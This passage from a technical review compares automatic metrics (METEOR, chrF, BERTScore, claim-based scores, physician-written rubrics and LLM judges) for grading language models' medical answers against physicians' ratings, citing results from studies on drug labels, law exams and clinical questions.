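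METEOR's correlation of 0.24 on rare-disease answers is just below that range. However, the researchers chose the 25 reports from each system on which the metrics disagreed most. The 175 reports are therefore useful for deciding which metric to trust when they disagree, but a poor guide to how well any metric does on ordinary reports.

A metric can be insensitive to wording and still be inaccurate. CRG, another metric in the comparison, is based only on which abnormalities a report mentions. It was among the metrics least affected by rephrasing, but its scores correlated negatively with the experts' judgments.

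In the X-ray study, BLEU-2 correlated negatively with quality at all six hospitals, from -0.20 to -0.48 against the original reports. Reports with more errors tended to score higher, likely because a long report has room for more errors and may also share more word pairs with its reference. On average, the Saudi reports had the fewest errors (2.4) and the lowest BLEU-2 scores, while the American reports, which were longer than average, had the most errors (4.1) and some of the highest scores.

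*RadRef* (2026) supports this explanation with a different set of X-ray reports that radiologists had reviewed. Across all patients, the number of errors correlated with report length alone (Kendall's tau = 0.546). To remove differences between patients, the researchers compared only reports about the same X-ray. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 then favoured the report with fewer errors in 42% to 52% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. Correlations pooled over many medical questions can mislead in the same way.

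*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found better results for overlap metrics on reports about cone-beam CT scans. Higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores correlated with fewer omissions (magnitude 0.45 to 0.48) and, less strongly, with fewer incorrect statements (0.32 to 0.36). A false statement may change only one word, so it can lower overlap less than an omission, which removes a whole phrase. If the same holds for medical answers, a low score would indicate missing advice more reliably than wrong advice.

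Wording matters less when the answer comes from a fixed list. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) had five people, who may not have been clinicians, rate short answers to questions about medical images, with 100 answers from each of three datasets. On two datasets, an LLM judge agreed with the raters better than the best word-matching metric, by 0.15 and 0.21 in Kendall's tau. In the third, the answers were comma-separated lists of standard terms, and the word-matching metrics were ahead by 0.03 to 0.08. A question such as which findings an X-ray shows leaves little room for paraphrase.

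### Questions about drug labels

*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to clinical question answering. It has 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels, the long official documents that describe prescription drugs in the United States. Factual questions draw on one section of a label, and multi-hop questions need two. A third type has no answer in the label and tests whether models refuse to answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the questions and reference answers from the labels.

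The models answered under three conditions: with no document, with the full label, and with only the relevant passages. An LLM judge decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference, and the researchers also computed BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Eight models have both kinds of score, with these averages:

| Material given to the model | Judge, factual | METEOR, factual | Judge, multi-hop | METEOR, multi-hop |
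|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Full label | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Relevant passages | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

METEOR follows the large changes, ranking the three conditions on factual questions in the same order as the judge. On multi-hop questions, however, it barely reflects the 8-percentage-point gain from having the full label. Refusals may partly explain this, because models with the full label wrongly declined to answer 28% of these questions, and refusals match little of the reference.

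METEOR is less reliable for comparing models under the same conditions. The next table shows four models that were given the relevant passages and asked factual questions.

| Model | Judge | METEOR | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.777 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.776 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.806 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.810 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

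The judge rated Llama and Ministral, an open model from Mistral, correct equally often, but their METEOR scores differ by 0.15. Ministral probably wrote shorter answers, which would lower METEOR and BLEU more than ROUGE-L. The researchers do not report the length of each model's answers, so this is a guess.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, which may have raised its METEOR scores. On multi-hop questions without any document, the judge accepted 52% of GPT-5.1's answers and 44% of GPT-4o-mini's, but GPT-4o-mini had the higher METEOR score (0.38 versus 0.33).

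Calculated from the published averages for all eight models, Kendall's tau between METEOR and the judge ranges from 0.19 to 0.77 across the six combinations of condition and question type. It is highest for factual questions without a document, where the models differed most. Llama 3.1 8B answered almost none of these correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered about a third. Tau is lowest for factual questions with the relevant passages, where the judge scored all eight models between 0.776 and 0.810. Differences that small may not matter much, whether METEOR or the judge is right.

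The judge is not a physician, and the researchers checked it on only 19 factual answers, graded by three annotators with backgrounds in computer science and biomedical data science. The judge rejected all seven answers that the annotators considered wrong, but also four of the 12 that they considered correct. Xiong and colleagues warn that it may penalize an answer for being more complete than a reference written from one short passage. METEOR shares this weakness, which could make its scores agree more with the judge's than either would with a pharmacist's.

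The questions resemble those that clinicians ask about medicines, so the differences between models probably carry over to clinical question answering. The absolute scores should not, because a model given the relevant passage can reuse the label's phrases, which the reference also uses. A physician explaining the same facts to a patient would probably score lower.

### A better result from law exams

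METEOR agreed with people much better in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law exams. Its validation set has three solutions to each of 15 cases: one from a person working alone, one from a person with AI help and one from a language model. Three reviewers graded every solution without knowing its origin. METEOR had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with their average grade, close to the LLM judge's 0.76. With only 45 solutions, the 95% confidence interval for METEOR is roughly 0.54 to 0.84, so the two may be equally good.

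Exam solutions in German law must name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and state the result, and graders give marks for every step. A complete solution therefore covers many of the same points as the reference, often in the language of the statute. METEOR's emphasis on recall suits this grading. Medical questions rarely prescribe the steps of an answer so closely, and a short reply can deserve full marks.

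Even in law, METEOR's correlation with the LLM judge varied across the study's three full sets of questions, at 0.61, 0.45 and 0.28. chrF's correlation reached 0.33 on one of them. Legal reviewers did not grade most of those answers, so it is unclear whether METEOR or the judge was wrong where their scores differed.

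## Methods that try to credit meaning

The simplest way to credit more correct answers is to keep METEOR or chrF and write more references. Other methods replace the count of shared words with word vectors, lists of claims, physicians' criteria or a grade from a language model.

### Several references

With a second reference, METEOR and chrF can each score the candidate against both references and use the higher score. If the second reference for the ibuprofen question is "Discontinue NSAIDs, which are nephrotoxic", the correct answer "Discontinue ibuprofen since NSAIDs are nephrotoxic" matches four of the reference's five words. The answer's METEOR score under the 2005 formula rises from 0.24 to 0.62, and its chrF score rises from 26 to about 69.

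The wrong answer "Continue ibuprofen because it can protect the kidneys" still scores 0.74 on METEOR and 67 on chrF because it closely matches the first reference. That is still higher than the correct answer on METEOR and only about two points lower on chrF.

No realistic number of references can cover every valid wording. If an answer makes five points and an expert could word each in three ways, there are 3⁵, or 243, versions with the same content and order, and three references cover only three of them.

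Yim and colleagues measured the effect of extra references on LLM judges, though not on METEOR or chrF. The table gives Spearman's rho with doctors' ratings of English answers about skin conditions and wounds.

| Judge and topic | 1 reference | 2 references | 3 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, skin | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
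| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Adding references helped on wounds but not on skin conditions, possibly because the skin references varied so much. A language model can already recognize many paraphrases, so the new vocabulary in extra references helps it less than it would help METEOR or chrF.

References also take a lot of expert time to write. The wound-care test set has 93 questions and 279 answers by medical professionals. If each answer took ten minutes, all 279 would take about 46 hours, compared with about 16 hours for one reference per question.

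### Comparing words by their vectors

BERTScore keeps precision and recall but drops the requirement that words be identical or listed as synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe the calculation:

1. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it.
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every candidate token and every reference token. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.
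3. For each reference token, it takes the highest similarity to any candidate token. The average of these values is the recall. The same procedure in the other direction gives the precision.
4. The score is the balanced F-score of the two.

Suppose the reference is "Stop ibuprofen" and the candidate is "Discontinue ibuprofen". If the two verbs have a similarity of 0.90 and the two occurrences of "ibuprofen" have 0.98, precision, recall and the F-score are all 0.94. A metric that counted only identical words would give 0.5.

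BERTScore also lets several tokens match the same token, so "high", "blood" and "pressure" can each get credit for resembling "hypertension". METEOR allows each word only one match. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". METEOR and BLEU score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is meant to correct such errors.

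Opposites can also have similar vectors. In an invented example where "continue" has a similarity of 0.86 to "stop", "Continue ibuprofen" scores 0.92, only 0.02 below the correct instruction. This happens because the language model learns its vectors by predicting words from their context, and opposites often occur in the same contexts. In a clinical note, "the patient has a history of" can precede either "hypertension" or "hypotension", with similar words about blood pressure and medication nearby. The two terms may also share a token if the software splits off "tension".

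*Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) describes a translation that differs from the reference only in using "anger" instead of "happiness" but still gets a BERTScore of 0.85. Vectors trained on medical text don't necessarily solve this. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) uses a medical model to compare short texts but warns that the model may rate "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" as highly similar.

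*MedMeta* (2026) tested this on longer texts. Language models wrote conclusions from medical studies, once with the correct evidence and once with negated evidence. The average BERTScores differed by at most 0.01, and in four of six comparisons the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher.

BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight, but this can make negation count even less. A word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. If "not" appears in half the references and a drug name in one of a hundred, "not" gets a weight of 0.69 and the drug name gets 4.6. Rarity is a poor measure of clinical importance here. *Clinical BERTScore* (2023), which adapts the metric to medical speech transcripts, similarly criticizes the original for not accounting for how much some words matter clinically.

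Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. In the rare-disease study, all six models averaged between 0.84 and 0.88. To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues subtract a baseline b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divide by 1 − b. With a baseline of 0.83, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.29 and 0.84 becomes 0.06. This spreads the scores out without changing their ranking. In the studies that tested both metrics on medical answers, BERTScore agreed with physicians modestly better than METEOR did.

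### Checking claims

A more direct method is to test whether the candidate's claims follow from the reference and the reference's claims from the candidate. Yotkova and colleagues do this with a metric called CAP. A small language model first combines the question with each answer to form a statement. A language-inference model then estimates the probability that one statement entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. For each direction,

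D = P(entailment) + 0.3 × P(neutral)

and the final score is

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → candidate) + 0.15 × D(candidate → reference)

CAP ranked the more correct of two answers higher in 77.7% of pairs, compared with 53.7% for METEOR. But its formula gives too little credit to answers that add true detail. When a candidate contains only half of the reference's content, the reference entails the candidate but not the reverse, so the score is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90. When a candidate contains all of the reference's content plus a true detail, only the candidate entails the reference, so the score falls to 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.41.

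In the tests, CAP ranked the complete answer with added detail above the partial one in only 16.3% of pairs, while METEOR did so in 70.7%. CAP also gave low scores to valid answers that differed in content from the reference, as good medical answers often do.

Splitting an answer into separate claims should help, because an extra detail then affects only its own claim. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) uses a language model to split biomedical answers into "nuggets", short statements of single facts. Experts write the reference nuggets. The program turns each nugget into a vector and counts two nuggets as a match if their vectors are similar enough. Recall is the share of the experts' nuggets that the answer covers, and precision is the share of the answer's nuggets that match one of the experts' nuggets.

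To check the recall score, Gupta and colleagues used it to rank 30 systems on 40 questions and compared that ranking with one based on experts' labels. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.65 to 0.76, depending on the vectors used. The label-based ranking also used vectors to group similar sentences, which may have raised the agreement. Matching by vectors also brings back the difficulty with opposites, since "ibuprofen harms the kidneys" and "ibuprofen protects the kidneys" could count as the same nugget.

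BioACE was much worse at finding harmful advice. Language models labelled each sentence as required, borderline, unnecessary or inappropriate, with "inappropriate" meaning that it could harm the patient. The resulting rankings of systems by harmfulness had a Spearman correlation of at most 0.41 with the experts' ranking. Several models never used the "inappropriate" label.

TBFact, a metric for summaries of cancer cases, also scores details within a claim. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) designed it with oncologists and describe it in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*. A fact consists of a mention, such as a treatment, and attributes, such as its date. A fact gets one point if the other text supports the mention and all its attributes, half a point if it supports the mention but not every attribute, and none otherwise. For example, if a summary reports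 the right chemotherapy in the wrong month, that fact gets half a point. TBFact calculates precision from the candidate's facts and recall from the reference's.

The researchers also tried checking the candidate's facts against the patient's record, which requires no reference. The table shows agreement with doctors' ratings at one German hospital, measured as the mean of three correlation coefficients.

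| Facts checked against | Case summaries | Treatment recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's reference | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Patient's record | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Checking an answer against the record can catch invented facts, but it cannot show whether the answer includes the points that matter, because a record supports many true but unimportant facts. Gemma's recommendations scored 0.61 against the record but only 0.17 against the reference.

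Claim-level recall can under-credit a good answer for leaving out optional facts, even when it handles paraphrase well and a person does the matching. In one of the datasets, doctors compared the summaries with the reference fact by fact and found only about 40% of the reference's facts in them. Yet they rated the same summaries about 4 out of 5 overall and judged about 88% of the summaries' facts correct. One expert gave full marks to a summary that was much less detailed than the expert's own reference.

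### Criteria written by physicians

Rubric grading replaces the reference answer with a list of criteria. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring. Criteria for desirable content carry positive points, and criteria for errors or safety risks carry negative ones. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the highest possible positive total. An invented rubric for the ibuprofen question could work like this:

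| Criterion | Points | "Discontinue ibuprofen since NSAIDs are nephrotoxic" | "Continue ibuprofen because it can protect the kidneys" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises stopping ibuprofen | 8 | Met | Not met |
| Explains the risk to the kidneys | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Advises continuing ibuprofen | -8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 13/16 = 0.81 | -8/16 = -0.50 |

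The correct answer now easily outscores the incorrect one, whatever words it uses. The physician can also decide how heavily to penalize each omission or error, whereas METEOR and chrF base the penalty on the number of words or letters involved. But the rubric only penalizes errors its authors anticipated. An answer that stopped ibuprofen and recommended a dangerous dose of another drug could still score 1.00 here, because no criterion covers the dose.

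This kind of sum also lets good content offset a serious error. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, instead gives no credit to an answer whose coverage falls below a minimum that its researchers calibrated with physicians.

A grader still has to decide whether each criterion is met. In the original HealthBench validation, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians. Macro-F1 is the average of the F-scores for "met" and "not met", and guessing would give about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search answers, repeated the test on 3,000 responses and got 0.707. However, the physicians in this test graded only 34 criteria, which many conversations share. In that study's sample, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, so the validation provides little evidence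 of how accurately the grader marked most of them.

Physicians do not always agree on such verdicts either. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently mark the same responses. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts.

The study also shows why criteria written for one country may not work in another. An answer that correctly tells someone in Japan to call 119 would fail a criterion that names a foreign emergency number. For criteria that the researchers changed from a plain translation, the changes reversed 17.7% of verdicts, compared with 7.3% from re-grading alone. The ranking of 18 models changed much less, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 between the two versions. As with overlap metrics, the ranking of systems can stay stable even when many verdicts on single answers are wrong.

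Writing criteria takes even more expert work than writing references. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that HealthBench required 262 physicians. Language models can write criteria more cheaply, but the survey cites a test in which replacing them with expert-written ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. As a compromise, a model can draft criteria for experts to revise. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, specialists accepted the model's proposal for 81% of criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch, although the model was adapting existing criteria rather than inventing them.

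HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, each with a physician-written rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that it adjusts scores for length because longer answers can affect automated grading. When a rubric's criteria are mostly positive, an answer can easily gain points by listing every possible recommendation.

### Language models as judges

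An LLM judge can grade an answer with no list of criteria, using only a short prompt. A typical prompt contains:

- the patient's question
- the candidate answer
- one or more reference answers, if available
- a definition of what to judge, such as accuracy
- a scale and an instruction to return a score

If the prompt has no reference, the judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge. In tests by Yim and colleagues, GPT-4o's correlation with doctors fell from 0.44 with one reference to 0.19 with none on skin questions, and from 0.31 to 0.22 on wound questions. The rare-disease study by Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller loss for GPT-4 and a large one for some open models. But a judge given a reference may mark down a valid answer that differs from it.

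Zhao and colleagues tested how much prompt wording matters, using four prompts that ranged from a bare request for an accuracy score to a definition of accuracy with a detailed scale. With a reference, GPT-4 and GPT-4o's correlations with physicians stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 across all four. The open models' results varied more, especially without a reference.

They then had each judge score every answer 50 times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. On the scale of 1 to 5, the average variance was 0.009 for GPT-4 and 0.048 for GPT-4o. Each of the four open models repeated its own scores exactly in every run. Even when the average variance is low, scores for a single answer can vary widely. The physicians gave a 5 to one answer about whether a rare disease is hereditary, but GPT-4o gave it a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%, so a single run could have produced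 any of these scores.

The judges' scores correlated only weakly with answer length (0.03 to 0.16), no more than the physicians' scores did. This is weak evidence that the judges ignore length, because longer answers may also have been better or worse in other ways. A stricter test for length bias would pad the same answer and check whether its score changed.

The evidence on self-preference was also unclear. The Gemma 3 judge rated answers from Gemma 2, an older model in the same family, 0.85 points higher than the physicians did. However, it also rated the other five models' answers about 0.57 points higher than the physicians did on average, and the Llama judge overrated Gemma 2's answers almost as much as the Gemma 3 judge did. Most of the 0.85-point difference therefore looks like general leniency.

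Zhao and colleagues also reviewed some of the GPT-4 judge's mistakes. The judge gave high scores to well-organized answers with serious errors about how a disease works or is inherited, and it penalized cautious phrasing that the physicians found acceptable. The first kind of mistake resembles an overlap metric's, since good presentation can hide a wrong fact.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges and used a better design for detecting self-preference. They built a benchmark called MedQADE from 3,800 fill-in-the-gap flashcards for medical students. Five language models answered each question, and ten physicians labelled the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. Nine language models then did the same labelling task with the same reference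 answers.

On the questions where none of the five models reproduced the reference exactly, physicians judged 59% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct, but exact matching would have scored all of its answers zero.

The next table compares the judges' verdicts with the physicians' majority verdict on 200 questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement adjusted for chance. The first row is the average for one physician compared with the other nine.

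| Judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 88.3% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.33 |

The best judge was about as close to the consensus as a single physician. A majority vote of five judges barely improved on Gemini 3 Flash alone. The researchers used small, fast models with the lowest available reasoning settings, so larger current models may do better. But the answers only had to fill a gap in a sentence, which is easier to grade than a paragraph of advice with several claims.

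Philipp and colleagues measured bias by comparing each judge's verdicts with those of judges from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five models accepted their own answers more often than the outside judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often than the outside judges did. Five of six comparisons within a family also showed a preference, of 4 to 12 points.

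A bias of that size could change a ranking, since the two most accurate models in the study were only 9 points apart. The study used other language models, not physicians, for comparison, so some of the gap may come from outside judges that were too strict. Still, developers should avoid using a judge from the same family as any system they are comparing.

The judges also rarely abstained from giving a verdict. The median physician abstained on 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. Developers therefore cannot rely on these judges to flag the answers that need a physician's review, although a low abstention rate is fine if the verdicts are right.

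### Reporting and checking a score

An evaluator who uses METEOR or chrF should report enough detail for someone else to reproduce the score:

- For METEOR, the package and version, the kinds of match, the values of α, β and γ, and how the software splits text into words.
- For chrF, the line of settings that SacreBLEU prints.
- For both, the number of references, the rule for combining them, and whether the program averages scores or pools counts over the test set.

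Yim and colleagues do much of this for their own metrics in a short appendix listing the software, main settings and exact model versions. For an LLM judge, the report should also include the full prompt, the temperature, the number of runs and whether the judge had a reference.

These details make a score reproducible. To check whether it is also valid, the evaluator needs to compare the metric's scores with expert ratings of a sample of answers from the same task. The sample should include correct answers in unfamiliar wording and wrong answers that stay close to the reference, because a random sample may contain few of either. If the aim is to compare systems, the sample should include answers from each of them to check whether equally good answers get similar scores. At least two experts should rate the same answers, since their agreement shows how well a metric could reasonably do.

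A small sample of answers can reveal a large problem with a metric, but it can't reliably show which of two similar metrics is better. If a metric's correlation with expert ratings is 0.5 on 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.26 to 0.68. With 200 answers, it narrows to about 0.39 to 0.60.

It also helps to decide in advance how closely an automatic grader must match physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared a grader with the majority verdict of three senior physicians, who independently marked 159 responses against the rubrics. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too lenient for small samples, because a wide interval can include the physicians' average even when the grader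 is clearly worse. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to be above a fixed minimum.
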